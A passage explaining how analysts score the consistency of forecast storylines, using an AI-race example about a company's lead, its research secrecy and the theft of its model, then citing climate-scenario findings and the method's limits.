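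An analyst using the method scores how strongly each assumption in a storyline encourages or discourages every other one, usually on a scale from −3 to +3. Suppose an AI storyline assumes that one company has a wide lead, that it keeps its research secret, and that spies steal its best model. The analyst might judge that secrecy adds 1 to the score for a wide lead and subtracts 1 from the score for a narrow lead, while the theft subtracts 2 from the score for a wide lead and adds 2 to the score for a narrow one. The totals are −1 for a wide lead and +1 for a narrow one, so the wide lead is inconsistent with the storyline's other assumptions, which favour a narrow lead. The analyst repeats this check for each assumption, and a computer can do it for every possible combination of assumptions.

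Schweizer and Kriegler found that the four main storylines varied widely in consistency. The scenario set also contained too few futures in which the world develops by burning a great deal of carbon. Such futures are particularly dangerous but scored well for consistency, so a systematic check doesn't necessarily make forecasts less alarming.

The scores are still human judgements, and a consistent future can be very unlikely. An inconsistent storyline can also be realistic, because the world may stay in an unstable state for years before something changes. But someone who disagrees with a score can change it and see which futures now pass the test. If CFG scored all 512 of its combinations this way, the futures that passed might include some that its staff had discarded, and perhaps a few that nobody had considered worth a story.
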